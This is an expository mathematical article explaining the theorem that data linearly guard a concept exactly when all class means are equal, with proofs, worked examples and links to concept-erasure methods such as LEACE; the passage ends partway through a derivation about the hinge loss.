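# Equal Class Means and Linear Guardedness: The Theorem, Its Proof and the Erasure Methods It Explains

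## What the theorem says and the terms it uses

Machine-learning models turn each input, such as a word, a biography or an X-ray, into a long list of numbers called a vector, and later programs work from the vector instead of the input. Vectors often contain more information than the later program needs. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, trained a linear classifier on GloVe, a widely used set of vectors for English words, and it separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. Someone who builds a hiring tool on such vectors may want to alter them first, so that no linear classifier can recover gender. Researchers call this *concept erasure*. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a medical example, in which centres share vectors in place of chest X-rays and do not want recipients to learn which patients had a chest tube.

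If one classifier trained on the altered vectors fails, another might still succeed. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that covers all linear predictors. Under any convex loss, linear predictors do no better than a predictor that ignores the vectors if and only if every class has the same mean vector. To check this for gender, one averages the vectors of the male examples and those of the female examples, then compares the two averages. A linear predictor of gender can use the vectors to reduce some convex loss exactly when the averages differ in at least one coordinate.

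### Scores, losses and the constant predictor

Let $X$ be the representation, a random vector in $d$ dimensions. The randomness is only that of drawing an example, from a population or from the rows of a dataset. Let $Z$ be the concept, a label with $k$ possible classes in "one-hot" form, which means a vector with a 1 in the position of the true class and 0 everywhere else. Binary gender has $k=2$; the part-of-speech labels that Belrose and colleagues use in one experiment have $k=18$. The class-conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i]$ is the average of $X$ over the examples of class $i$, and for two classes the mean difference is

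$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=0].$$

A linear predictor computes one real-valued score per class,

$$\eta(x) = b + Wx,$$

where $W$ is a $k \times d$ matrix of weights and $b$ is a vector of $k$ biases. (Because of the bias the function is strictly affine, but the literature says "linear".) To classify an example, one picks the class with the highest score. With two classes a single score often suffices, namely the lead of class 1 over class 0.

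A loss $\mathcal{L}(\eta, z)$ puts a price on the scores $\eta$ when the true class is $z$. Three losses account for most linear classifiers in use. Logistic regression minimises the cross-entropy,

$$\mathcal{L}(\eta,z) = -\log \frac{e^{\eta_z}}{\sum_{j} e^{\eta_j}},$$

in which the fraction, the softmax, is the probability that the predictor assigns to the true class. Least-squares classification minimises the squared loss $\lVert \eta - z \rVert^2$, the squared distance between the scores and the one-hot label. Support vector machines minimise the hinge loss, which for several classes has the form

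$$\mathcal{L}(\eta,z) = \max\Bigl\{0,\ \max_{j \neq z}\,(1 + \eta_j - \eta_z)\Bigr\}$$

and falls to zero once the score of the true class leads every other score by at least 1.

All three are convex in the scores. A loss is convex if, for any two score vectors $\eta$ and $\eta'$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathcal{L}(t\eta + (1-t)\eta',\, z) \le t\,\mathcal{L}(\eta,z) + (1-t)\,\mathcal{L}(\eta',z),$$

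so that the penalty at an average of scores never exceeds the average of the penalties. For the squared loss this is elementary. The hinge loss is a maximum of affine functions, and any such maximum is convex; *Resource-Efficient Gesture Recognition through Convexified Attention* (2026) contains the short proof. The cross-entropy is a log-sum-exp function, also convex, minus one of the scores.

The zero-one loss, the most natural measure of classification error, is not convex. It is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. For an example of class 1, with a single score and a threshold at zero, the scores $-3$ and $1$ have losses of 1 and 0. The average of these losses is one half, but the loss at the average score, $-1$, is 1, which is higher than convexity allows. A theorem about convex losses therefore does not automatically apply to accuracy. Practitioners rarely train on the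 zero-one loss anyway, because it is computationally hard to minimise. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents the hinge, squared and logistic losses as surrogates for it.

A constant predictor sets $W=0$ and gives every example the same scores $b$. All it can use is how common the classes are. The lowest expected loss within its reach is the *trivially attainable loss*,

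$$L_\tau = \inf_{b \in \mathbb{R}^k} \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(b, Z)].$$

Under cross-entropy the best constant scores are the logarithms of the class frequencies. The softmax then returns the frequencies themselves, and the expected loss is the entropy of the label distribution. For two equally common classes that is $\log 2$, about 0.693. The same calculation for the other two losses, and for a label with a 90/10 split, gives these values:

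| Loss | Best constant predictor | $L_\tau$, 50/50 split | $L_\tau$, 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | log class frequencies as scores | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Squared | class frequencies as scores | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Hinge | equal scores at 50/50; common class ahead by 1 at 90/10 | 1 | 0.2 |

A loss means little unless it is compared with $L_\tau$. For example, a gender classifier with a cross-entropy of 0.5 does better than the best constant predictor if the classes are balanced, but worse if they are split 90/10.

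### Guardedness

Belrose and colleagues define guardedness as a kind of worst case. Fix a class $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that contains all the constant ones, and a class $\mathfrak{L}$ of losses. For any random vector $X'$ that someone might supply in place of $X$, there is a best expected loss that predictors in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach from it. The data $X$ guard $Z$ if, for every loss in $\mathfrak{L}$, no alternative $X'$ makes that best loss any higher:

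$$X \in \operatorname*{argmax}_{X'}\ \inf_{\eta \in \mathcal{V}}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X'), Z)\bigr] \quad \text{for every } \mathcal{L} \in \mathfrak{L}.$$

Here $X'$ ranges over all $d$-dimensional random vectors with a finite mean, whatever their dependence on $Z$. In the paper's words, guarded data are "among the worst possible distributions" for the predictor.

This is equivalent to requiring that no predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ beats the best constant one. To prove the equivalence, suppose first that $X$ guards $Z$, and consider the null vector $X' = 0$. Every predictor is constant on $X'$, so the best loss from $X'$ is $L_\tau$. Because $X$ guards $Z$, the best loss from $X$ is at least this high. It is also at most $L_\tau$, because $\mathcal{V}$ contains the constant predictors. So it equals $L_\tau$, and no predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ beats the best constant one.

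For the other direction, suppose the best loss from $X$ is $L_\tau$. The constant predictors can also be used with any rival $X'$, so the best loss from $X'$ is at most $L_\tau$. No rival has a higher best loss than $X$, so $X$ is guarded by definition.

The argument requires only that $\mathcal{V}$ contain the constant predictors. It does not use convexity or linearity, so it would apply unchanged to a class of neural networks that contains them. *Linear guardedness* is the special case in which $\mathcal{V}$ is the class of all linear predictors $b + Wx$ and $\mathfrak{L}$ is the class of all nonnegative losses that are convex in the scores.

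### The earlier definition by V-information

A year earlier, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, had defined guardedness in terms of information. Mutual information was too strict a measure because it is zero only when $X$ and $Z$ are statistically independent, so it includes information that no linear predictor could extract. They instead used the framework from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which measures only the information that a limited observer can use. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is of no use to someone who cannot decrypt it.

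The construction runs as follows. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that output probabilities for $Z$. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest expected cross-entropy that the family can reach when it sees $X$,

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f[X](Z)\bigr],$$

and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the lowest it can reach without seeing anything. The V-information, written $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z)$, is the amount by which access to $X$ lowers the best expected cross-entropy: one takes $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ and subtracts the conditional V-entropy from it.

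If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the V-information is Shannon's mutual information. Unlike mutual information, the V-information for a smaller family can increase when the data is processed, for example by decryption. Xu and colleagues also impose a condition they call optional ignorance, which requires that for any probabilities a predictor in the family can output, the family also contains a predictor that outputs them regardless of the input. Without this condition, the V-information could be negative. Belrose and colleagues similarly require $\mathcal{V}$ to contain all constant functions.

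Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell work with a binary $Z$ and take $\mathcal{V}$ to be the log-linear models (linear scores followed by a softmax). They say that an alteration $h$ of the vectors $\varepsilon$-guards them if $I_{\mathcal{V}}(h(X) \to Z) < \varepsilon$. If the labels are balanced and the best achievable cross-entropy is 0.65, the V-information is about 0.043, so the vectors are 0.05-guarded but not 0.01-guarded.

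$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the trivially attainable loss under cross-entropy. So if cross-entropy is the only loss in $\mathfrak{L}$, data guard $Z$ in the sense of Belrose and colleagues exactly when they have zero V-information, i.e. when they are $\varepsilon$-guarded for every positive $\varepsilon$. The newer definition also covers other losses. For linear predictors, requiring guardedness against all convex losses is no stronger than requiring it against cross-entropy alone, because the constant predictor is optimal under cross-entropy only if the class means are equal, and equal class means guard against every other convex loss. The older definition has the advantage of being graded, whereas linear guardedness either holds or fails, and the theorem does not measure how much a predictor gains from a mean difference of a given size.

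The word "guarded" comes from *Null It Out* (2020), where Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues used it for data from which no classifier in a given family predicts $Z$ more accurately than a guess at the majority class. Belrose and colleagues linked it to class means in 2023, describing the link as "a previously unnoticed equivalence". This equivalence has since become a standard starting point. A privacy analysis by He and colleagues builds on it, and *MidSteer* (2026), a framework for steering generative models with affine maps, uses a version restricted to the squared loss.

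### The theorem

Let $X$ be a random vector in $\mathbb{R}^d$ with a finite first moment, and let $Z$ be a one-hot label with $k$ classes, each of positive probability. Then the following conditions are equivalent.

1. $X$ linearly guards $Z$.
2. For every nonnegative loss $\mathcal{L}$ that is convex in the scores, no linear predictor improves on the trivially attainable loss: $\inf_{b,W} \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(b + WX, Z)] = L_\tau$.
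3. Every class has the same mean: $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i] = \mathbb{E}[X]$ for all $i$.

Conditions 1 and 2 are equivalent by the null-vector argument above. The main result is that they are also equivalent to condition 3. Equal means are sufficient by Jensen's inequality, and their necessity follows from the derivatives of the cross-entropy at the best constant predictor.

Belrose and colleagues list two further equivalent conditions. The first is that $X$ and $Z$ have zero covariance. The second, called statistical parity in the study of fairness, is that every linear predictor, whatever its task, has the same average score in every class of $Z$. If the class means are equal, parity follows because the average of $b + WX$ over class $i$ is $b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i]$, which is then the same for every class. Conversely, the identity map $x \mapsto x$ is linear, and parity for the identity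 map is equality of the means.

A small dataset from the same paper, used there for another purpose, illustrates the theorem. Four points in the plane are equally likely. Class 1 consists of $(1,2)$ and $(-1,0)$, and class 0 consists of $(1,0)$ and $(-1,-2)$. The class means are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, so $\delta = (0,2)$, and by the theorem some linear predictor must beat the constant one under some convex loss. The score $x_2 - x_1$ does so under the hinge loss. It is $1$ on both points of class 1 and $-1$ on both points of class 0, which lowers the loss from 1 to 0. The first coordinate alone does not help, because it is $1$ and $-1$ equally often in both classes.

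EleutherAI's follow-up post, *diff in means*, considers two-class predictors with a single score $\beta^{\top}x + \alpha$ and losses that fall as the score moves towards the correct class, such as cross-entropy and hinge. Such a predictor can beat the best constant only if $\beta$ has a positive inner product with $\delta$. In the example, the successful score has weights $(-1,1)$, whose inner product with $\delta = (0,2)$ is 2, whereas the first coordinate has weights $(1,0)$ and inner product 0. The converse also holds under a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, so any direction with a positive inner product beats the best constant after suitable scaling and shifting. When $\delta = 0$, no direction has a positive inner product with it, which gives the binary case of the theorem.

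### What the assumptions rule out

A finite first moment means the expected length of $X$ is finite, so the class means exist. The condition excludes very heavy-tailed distributions such as the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. Any actual dataset satisfies it, because every average is a finite sum.

One-hot labels require each example to belong to exactly one class. Two attributes, such as gender and race, can be labeled together if each combination is its own class. Age can be labeled this way if it is divided into brackets, but not if it is treated as a number. For numerical concepts, Belrose and colleagues give a weaker result, that zero covariance between $X$ and $Z$ is equivalent to guardedness under the squared loss alone.

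If a class had probability zero, its mean would be undefined, so condition 3 would be meaningless. Under cross-entropy, the best constant score for that class would be the logarithm of zero, which is also undefined. Dropping empty classes from the list avoids both problems.

The restriction to linear predictors matters most in practice. The theorem covers every choice of $W$ and $b$, however they are fitted, so it applies to logistic regression, linear support vector machines and least squares, with or without a penalty on large weights. It does not cover neural networks with a hidden layer or other nonlinear predictors. These may still recover $Z$ from data with equal class means, because that condition is much weaker than independence.

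Nonnegativity is close to a technicality. It ensures that the expected loss is well defined (possibly infinite), and adding a constant makes any loss with a lower bound nonnegative. The condition does rule out losses with no lower bound. Under $\mathcal{L}(\eta,z) = -\eta_z$, for example, a constant predictor could push its loss towards minus infinity by raising all its scores, so there would be no finite best constant loss to compare other predictors against.

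The theorem requires the loss to be convex in the scores. This excludes the zero-one loss, so the theorem gives no direct guarantee about accuracy. It also excludes robust losses that cap the penalty on badly misclassified points to limit the influence of outliers. Measures of ranking quality fall outside the theorem because they compare the scores of pairs of examples, and so are not expected losses over individual examples. The theorem needs nothing from the loss beyond convexity in the scores, so the loss may have kinks, as the hinge loss does, and may penalize errors on one class far more than errors on another.

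## Why equal means are enough

Theorem 3.1 of *LEACE* is the direction of the equivalence that concept erasure relies on. If the class means are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a loss below the trivially attainable $L_\tau$, for any convex loss function. The four-line proof depends on Jensen's inequality and is easier to follow with an example, preferably one where the result looks implausible.

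### A skewed dataset

Suppose two classes are equally common and the representation has a single coordinate $x$. Every example of class 0 is at $x=0$. An example of class 1 is at $x=-1$ with probability 0.9 and at $x=+9$ with probability 0.1. The mean of class 1 is $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 9 = 0$, the same as the mean of class 0. Yet the classes never overlap, and a threshold at $x=-0.5$ classifies 95% of the examples correctly.

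Let the predictor be a single score $s = b + wx$, equal to the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 0. Its cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-s})$ for an example of class 1 and $\log(1+e^{s})$ for an example of class 0. With $b=0$ and $w=0$, every example has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693, which is the trivially attainable loss for balanced classes. Most of class 1 lies to the left of class 0, so a negative slope seems the obvious way to lower the loss. The table gives the loss at each point for three slopes, all with $b=0$.

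| Slope $w$ | Class 0 at 0 (50% of data) | Class 1 at −1 (45%) | Class 1 at +9 (5%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −0.1 | 0.693 | 0.644 | 1.241 | 0.699 |
| −1 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 9.000 | 0.938 |

A slope of $-0.1$ lowers the loss by 0.049 on each point at $-1$ and raises it by 0.548 on each point at $+9$. There are nine points at $-1$ for every point at $+9$, so the loss falls by about 0.44 on those nine and rises by 0.548 on the one, which is a net increase. At a slope of $-1$, the loss falls by about 3.4 on the nine points and rises by 8.3 on the one.

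The rare point is nine times as far from zero as the common ones, on the other side, so its score is nine times as far in the wrong direction as theirs are in the right one. If the loss were linear in $s$, the combined decrease in loss on the common points would exactly cancel the increase on the rare point. Because the loss curves upward, the increase is larger.

Positive slopes are no better, because at zero bias the slopes $w$ and $-w$ have the same expected loss. This follows from $\log(1+e^{-s}) = \log(1+e^{s}) - s$ and the fact that $s$ averages zero over class 1. The lecture slides *Linear Predictors Part 2* note that the expected cross-entropy is convex in the bias and weights together. A convex function with equal values at $w$ and $-w$ has its minimum at $w=0$, so at zero bias no slope gives a lower expected loss than zero. The theorem extends this to every bias, every convex loss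 and any number of dimensions and classes.

### Jensen's inequality

For a convex function $f$ and a random score vector $S$ with a finite mean, Jensen's inequality is

$$f(\mathbb{E}[S]) \le \mathbb{E}[f(S)].$$

The definition of convexity is the special case of Jensen's inequality in which $S$ has two possible values. MacKay (2003) gives a physical version of the inequality in *Jensen's inequality for convex functions*, a section of a textbook on information theory. If weights are placed along a curve that bends upward, their centre of gravity lies above the curve.

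In the skewed dataset, the loss on class 1 is $\log(1+e^{-s})$. With a slope of $-0.1$, nine tenths of the class has $s=0.1$ and a loss of 0.644, and one tenth has $s=-0.9$ and a loss of 1.241. The average $s$ is 0 and the average loss is 0.704, compared with a loss of 0.693 at $s=0$. The slope therefore raises the average loss on class 1 by 0.011. Since class 1 is half the data, the expected loss over both classes rises by half as much, from 0.693 to 0.699.

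The general proof uses a line that touches the curve at one point and never rises above it. With several scores the line becomes a plane or hyperplane. Nobel (2021), in *Convexity*, states the fact as follows: for every point $u$ there is a vector $v$, called a subgradient, such that

$$f(s) \ge f(u) + \langle v,\, s-u \rangle \quad \text{for all } s.$$

If we set $u = \mathbb{E}[S]$, substitute $S$ for $s$ and average both sides, the last term is zero because $S - \mathbb{E}[S]$ has mean zero. This leaves Jensen's inequality. The note *Jensen Inequality* proves the one-dimensional case in the same way.

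To apply the inequality to cross-entropy with more than two classes, one needs the convexity of the log-sum-exp function, $\log \sum_j e^{\eta_j}$. The slides *Convex functions* derive it from the matrix of second derivatives. If $p_j$ is the softmax probability of class $j$, the second derivative in any direction $v$ is

$$\sum_j p_j v_j^2 - \Bigl(\sum_j p_j v_j\Bigr)^2.$$

This is the variance of a random variable that takes the value $v_j$ with probability $p_j$. A variance is never negative, so the function is convex.

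### The proof, line by line

Let $\eta(x) = b + Wx$ be any linear predictor and $\mathcal{L}$ any nonnegative loss that is convex in the scores. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X), Z)]
&= \sum_i \mathbb{P}(Z=i)\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X), i) \mid Z=i\bigr] && \text{(condition on the class)}\\
&\ge \sum_i \mathbb{P}(Z=i)\; \mathcal{L}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid Z=i],\, i\bigr) && \text{(Jensen)}\\
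&= \sum_i \mathbb{P}(Z=i)\; \mathcal{L}\bigl(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i],\, i\bigr) && \text{(linearity)}\\
&= \sum_i \mathbb{P}(Z=i)\; \mathcal{L}\bigl(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X],\, i\bigr) && \text{(equal means)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The scores in the last line, $b' = b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X]$, are the same for every example. The last line is therefore the expected loss of a constant predictor, which is at least $L_\tau$ by definition, so the loss of $\eta$ is also at least $L_\tau$. Constant predictors are linear predictors with $W=0$, so the lowest loss over all linear predictors is exactly $L_\tau$.

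The proof conditions on the class because the loss is a different function of the scores for each class, and Jensen's inequality applies to one function at a time. This step uses the assumptions that each class has positive probability and that the loss is nonnegative.

Averaging the scores over all classes together would give a false inequality. Suppose class 0 is at $x=-1$ and class 1 at $x=+1$, equally often, and the score is $5x$. The average score is 0, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.693. The actual loss is 0.007 because the score is high exactly when the label is 1, and averaging over both classes ignores that relation.

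The proof uses convexity only when it applies Jensen's inequality. This step also uses the finite first moment of $X$. For example, the hinge loss on the skewed dataset, in terms of the lead $s$, is $\max(0, 1-s)$ for class 1 and $\max(0, 1+s)$ for class 0. With $b=0$ and a slope of $-1$, the loss is 1 on class 0, 0 on the common points of class 1 and 10 on the rare ones. The average is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 10 = 1$, which is no better than the average loss of the best constant predictor.

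If the loss is capped at 2, as a robust loss might be, it is no longer convex. Every constant predictor still has an expected loss of 1. The sloped predictor's loss on each rare point falls from 10 to 2, which lowers its expected loss to 0.6 even though the class means have not changed. On this dataset, equal means prevent a sloped predictor from beating the constant ones only as long as the loss on a rare point can grow in proportion to its distance.

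The average of $b + WX$ over a class is $b$ plus $W$ times the average of $X$, so the bound depends on the class only through its mean. For a nonlinear predictor, the average score depends on more than the mean. On the skewed dataset, the score $2x^2 - 1$ is $-1$ on class 0, $1$ on the common points of class 1 and $161$ on the rare ones. This score has zero hinge loss and a cross-entropy of about 0.298.

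*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to predictors of this kind. A polynomial predictor of degree $N$ computes scores from products of up to $N$ coordinates of $X$. The paper uses the same four-line proof to show that such a predictor cannot beat a constant predictor under a convex loss if every such product has the same average in all classes. For $N=1$ this is the original theorem. For $N=2$ the classes must have the same mean and covariance matrix. The skewed dataset fails this condition because $x^2$ averages 0 in class 0 and 9 in class 1.

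One can also see the extension as the original theorem applied to a longer vector that includes the products as extra coordinates, because a polynomial in $X$ is linear in that vector. The theorem applies in the same way to any fixed list of features whose averages exist and are equal across classes.

The first three lines remain true without the assumption of equal means. They show that the expected loss is at least what the predictor would incur if every example were moved to its class mean, which is how *LEACE* explains the proof informally. If the class means differ, this lower bound may be far below $L_\tau$. With means at $-1$ and $+1$, for example, the cross-entropy at the means approaches zero as the slope grows, so the bound excludes no positive loss. If the means are equal, moving every example to its class mean puts them all at the same point, where no predictor can tell them apart.

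### Any convex loss

The replacement scores $b'$ depend on the predictor and the mean of the data, but not on the loss. If we set the weights of any trained linear predictor to zero and its bias to $b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X]$, the resulting constant predictor is at least as good under every convex loss.

The loss need not be differentiable. At a kink, several lines touch the curve from below, and the proof of Jensen's inequality works with any of them. But kinks and straight segments allow ties. On the skewed dataset with zero bias, the expected hinge loss is exactly 1 for slopes of $0$, $-0.1$ and $-1$, because the scores of class 1 all lie on the straight part of the loss. At a slope of $-2$, the common points are past the corner, where their loss is zero and can't fall further, while the loss on the rare points keeps growing, so the expected loss rises to 1.45.

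Ties cannot occur if the loss is strictly convex, meaning that its graph contains no straight segments. Jensen's inequality is then strict unless the score is constant within each class, and such a score must be the same in all classes because the class averages are equal. As He and colleagues note for two classes, a linear probe (a classifier trained to test for the concept) that reaches the optimum under such a loss gives every example the same score on the data used for erasure. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect under the hinge loss, because the constant predictor has no higher loss and a smaller penalty.

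### Any shape and any class proportions

The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of $X$ within a class beyond a finite mean. The classes may be skewed, have several clusters or differ greatly in spread. In the skewed dataset, for example, class 0 is a single point and class 1 has a variance of 9. By contrast, methods such as linear discriminant analysis justify the predictor they fit by assuming that each class is normally distributed and that the classes share a covariance matrix.

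The number of classes does not matter either. The argument also applies to a numerical concept such as age, if the average of $X$ is the same at every age. This condition is stronger than zero covariance, which is enough under the squared loss.

Class proportions enter the proof only as weights in a sum. Before any weighting, Jensen's inequality, linearity and equal means already give

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X), i) \mid Z=i\bigr] \ge \mathcal{L}(b', i) \quad \text{for each class } i,$$

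so the constant predictor $b'$ is at least as good as $\eta$ on every class separately. Multiplying these inequalities by any nonnegative weights and adding them up preserves the result. The common mean, and with it $b'$, also stays the same when the proportions change, since any mixture of classes with mean $\mu$ has mean $\mu$.

Practitioners often give a rare class more weight in training, or sample it more often. With equal class means, neither makes the concept linearly predictable. They only change $L_\tau$, the lowest loss a constant predictor can achieve. For example, if class 1 makes up 90% of the skewed dataset instead of half, adding a slope of $-0.1$ to the best constant score, $\log 9$, raises the cross-entropy from 0.325 to 0.330.

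Reweighting examples *within* a class, however, can move the class mean. Dropping the rare points at $+9$ from the skewed dataset moves the mean of class 1 to $-1$, while the mean of class 0 stays at 0. A linear predictor with a steep enough negative slope and a suitable bias can then bring the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero.

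## Why equal means are required

The skewed dataset without its rare points is an extreme case, because each class is a single point. More often the classes overlap heavily and their means differ slightly in a few coordinates. Even then, by the other half of the theorem, some linear predictor beats the best constant predictor under some convex loss.

This half of the theorem can be proved with a single well-chosen convex loss, whereas the proof by Jensen's inequality had to cover every convex loss. If $X$ linearly guards $Z$, no linear predictor beats the constant ones under any convex loss, including cross-entropy. It remains to show that the cross-entropy condition alone forces the class means to be equal.

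### The gradient at the best constant predictor

The best constant predictor under cross-entropy has the scores $\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. Its softmax returns $p_i$ for every example. The next step is to check whether adding a small weight matrix $W$ to this predictor lowers the loss.

The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the score of class $i$ is the softmax probability of class $i$, minus 1 if $i$ is the true class. At the best constant predictor this is $p_i - Z_i$. The weights enter the score through the product $W_i x$, where $W_i$ is row $i$ of $W$, so by the chain rule

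$$\nabla_{W_i}\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_i - Z_i)\,X\bigr] = -\operatorname{Cov}(X, Z_i) = -p_i\bigl(\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i] - \mathbb{E}[X]\bigr).$$

Taken over all classes, the gradient with respect to $W$ is minus the (transposed) cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$, whose entries are the covariances between the coordinates of $X$ and the class indicators. With two classes and a single score $b + w^{\top}x$, where $p$ is the probability of class 1, the gradient with respect to $w$ is

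$$-p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss. Every $p_i$ is positive, so the gradient is zero only if each class mean equals the overall mean. If the means differ, a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. For two classes this step is $w = t\delta$ with a small positive $t$, and the loss initially falls at the rate $p(1-p)\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ per unit of $t$. Some linear predictor then has a lower loss than the best constant predictor, so equal means are necessary for linear guardedness.

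A new one-dimensional dataset shows how much a linear predictor can gain from unequal class means. Class 1 makes up 90% of the data, split equally between $-1$ and $+1$. Class 0 is the other 10%, all at $0.5$. The mean is 0 for class 1 and 0.5 for class 0, so $\delta = -0.5$. With the bias at $\log 9$ and a slope of zero, the gradient with respect to the slope is $-0.09 \times (-0.5) = 0.045$, so a small negative slope should lower the loss. Changing the slope to $-0.1$ lowers the cross-entropy from 0.3251 to 0.3210. This fall of 0.0041 is slightly less than the 0.0045 expected from the gradient, because the loss curves upward. The best linear predictor has a bias of about 2.35, a slope of about $-0.6$ and a loss of 0.312.

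That predictor still gives every example a positive score, so it still assigns every example to class 1. Its loss is lower only because it is less confident at $0.5$, where all the class 0 examples lie, and more confident at $-1$, where there are no class 0 examples.

### Which losses are suitable

*LEACE* proves necessity in two steps. Lemma 3.2 gives conditions on a loss under which the argument works, and Theorem 3.3 verifies them for cross-entropy. The lemma assumes that the loss has partial derivatives in the scores, and that

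1. these derivatives are bounded;
2. for each class $i$, the derivative with respect to $\eta_i$ is the same whichever of the other classes is the true one;
3. this "off-class" derivative is never zero.

If a constant predictor minimises the expected loss among all linear predictors, the lemma concludes, every class has the mean $\mathbb{E}[X]$.

For the proof, let $a_i$ be the derivative with respect to $\eta_i$ on examples of class $i$, and $c_i$ the derivative on all other examples. A constant predictor gives every example the same scores, so $a_i$ and $c_i$ are fixed numbers. Setting the derivatives with respect to the bias $b_i$ and the weights $W_i$ to zero gives

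$$
\begin{aligned}
p_i a_i + (1-p_i)\,c_i &= 0,\\
p_i a_i\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i] + (1-p_i)\,c_i\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z\neq i] &= 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first equation says that $p_i a_i = -(1-p_i)c_i$. Substituting this into the second leaves

$$(1-p_i)\,c_i\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z\neq i] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i]\bigr) = 0.$$

Since $c_i$ is not zero, and $1-p_i$ is positive if there is more than one class, the difference in brackets must be zero. Class $i$ then has the same mean as the rest of the data, and therefore as the whole dataset. The same holds for every other class.

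Theorem 3.3 applies the lemma to cross-entropy. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\eta_i$ is the softmax probability of class $i$ on examples of other classes, and that probability minus 1 on examples of class $i$. The softmax probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so both forms of the derivative are bounded, and the first does not depend on which other class is the true one. The theorem also requires every class to have positive probability, so that the scores $\log p_i$ exist and a constant predictor attains $L_\tau$.

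Bounded derivatives let us differentiate inside the expectation. If they never exceed some number $K$ in size, a small change in the weights changes the loss on an example by at most a multiple of $K\lVert X\rVert$, which has a finite average. The squared loss has an unbounded derivative, $2(\eta_i - z_i)$, and on some distributions this makes the equivalence fail. Suppose $Z$ is a class label, 0 or 1, and $X = Z + T$, where $T$ is independent noise with mean zero and infinite variance. The class means differ by 1, but any predictor with a nonzero slope has an infinite expected squared loss, so none does better than the best constant predictor. The version of the equivalence in *MidSteer*, which concerns the squared loss alone, therefore needs a finite variance, which any actual dataset has.

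The second condition allows the proof to treat all the other classes as a single group with the mean $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z \neq i]$. If raising the score for class 1 increased the loss more on examples of class 2 than on examples of class 3, the equation would compare class 1 with a weighted average that gave extra weight to class 2. Cross-entropy with a separate weight for each class violates this condition, but the conclusion still holds because such weights have the same effect as different class proportions, and Theorem 3.3 holds for any positive proportions. The lemma's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for a loss to be suitable.

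The third condition excludes losses that ignore some of the classes. Suppose there are three classes, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-\eta_1})$ on class 1 and $\log(1+e^{\eta_1})$ on the other two. This loss is convex, but it depends only on whether an example belongs to class 1. If class 1 is at 0, class 2 at $-1$ and class 3 at $+1$, and classes 2 and 3 are equally common, then class 1 has the same mean as the other two combined. No linear predictor then beats the best constant one under this loss, although all three class means differ. For classes 2 and 3, the two equations in the proof reduce to $0=0$.

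The lemma does not require convexity, because a differentiable function has zero gradient at a minimum whether or not it is convex. Only the proof of sufficiency uses convexity, and it needs no derivatives and holds for every convex loss. The proof of necessity uses derivatives at one point and needs only one suitable loss. Failure to beat the constant predictor under some other convex loss may give no information about the means.

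### A difference in means that the hinge loss cannot use

The hinge loss of support vector machines is convex but not suitable in general, as the dataset with class 1 at $\pm 1$ and class 0 at $0.5$ shows. In terms of the lead $s$ of class 1 over class 0, the hinge loss is $\max(0, 1-s)$ on class 1 and $\max(0, 1+s)$ on class 0. The constant score $s=1$ has loss 0 on class 1 and loss 2 on class 0. Class 0 has probability $0.1$, so the expected loss is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$.

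Tilting this predictor does not lower its expected loss. With a slope of $-t$ and a bias of 1, for a small positive $t$, the score at $0.5$ falls by $0.5t$, which lowers the expected loss by $0.05t$. The score at $+1$ falls by $t$, which raises the expected loss by $0.45t$. The score at $-1$ rises by $t$, but the loss there stays at zero. In total, the expected loss rises by $0.4t$.

To rule out every other slope and bias, let $u$ and $v$ be the scores at $-1$ and $+1$. Since $0.5 = \tfrac14(-1) + \tfrac34(+1)$ and the score is linear in $x$, the score at $0.5$ is $\tfrac14 u + \tfrac34 v$. Write $h(s) = \max(0, 1-s)$, which is at least $1-s$. The loss on class 0 then satisfies

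$$
\begin{aligned}
\max\bigl(0,\ 1 + \tfrac14 u + \tfrac34 v\bigr)
&\ge 2 - \tfrac14(1-u) - \tfrac34(1-v)\\
&\ge 2 - \tfrac14 h(u) - \tfrac34 h(v).
\end{aligned}
$$

Class 0 has a weight of 0.1, and the two points of class 1 have weights of 0.45 each. The expected loss is therefore at least

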